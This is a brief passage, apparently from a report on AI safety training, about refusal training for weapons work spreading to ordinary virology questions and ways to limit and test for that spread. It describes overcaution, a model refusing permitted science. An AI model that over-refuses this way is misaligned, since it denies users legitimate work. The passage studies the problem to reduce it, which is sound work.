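This division is hard to achieve because refusals may spread to neighboring subjects, as they did in the retraining experiments. Training a model to refuse weapons work could then make it refuse some ordinary virology, and changing the classifier would not restore those answers. The paired training examples described earlier might limit the spread, and the developer could test the model with the classifier off to see which virology questions it still refuses.
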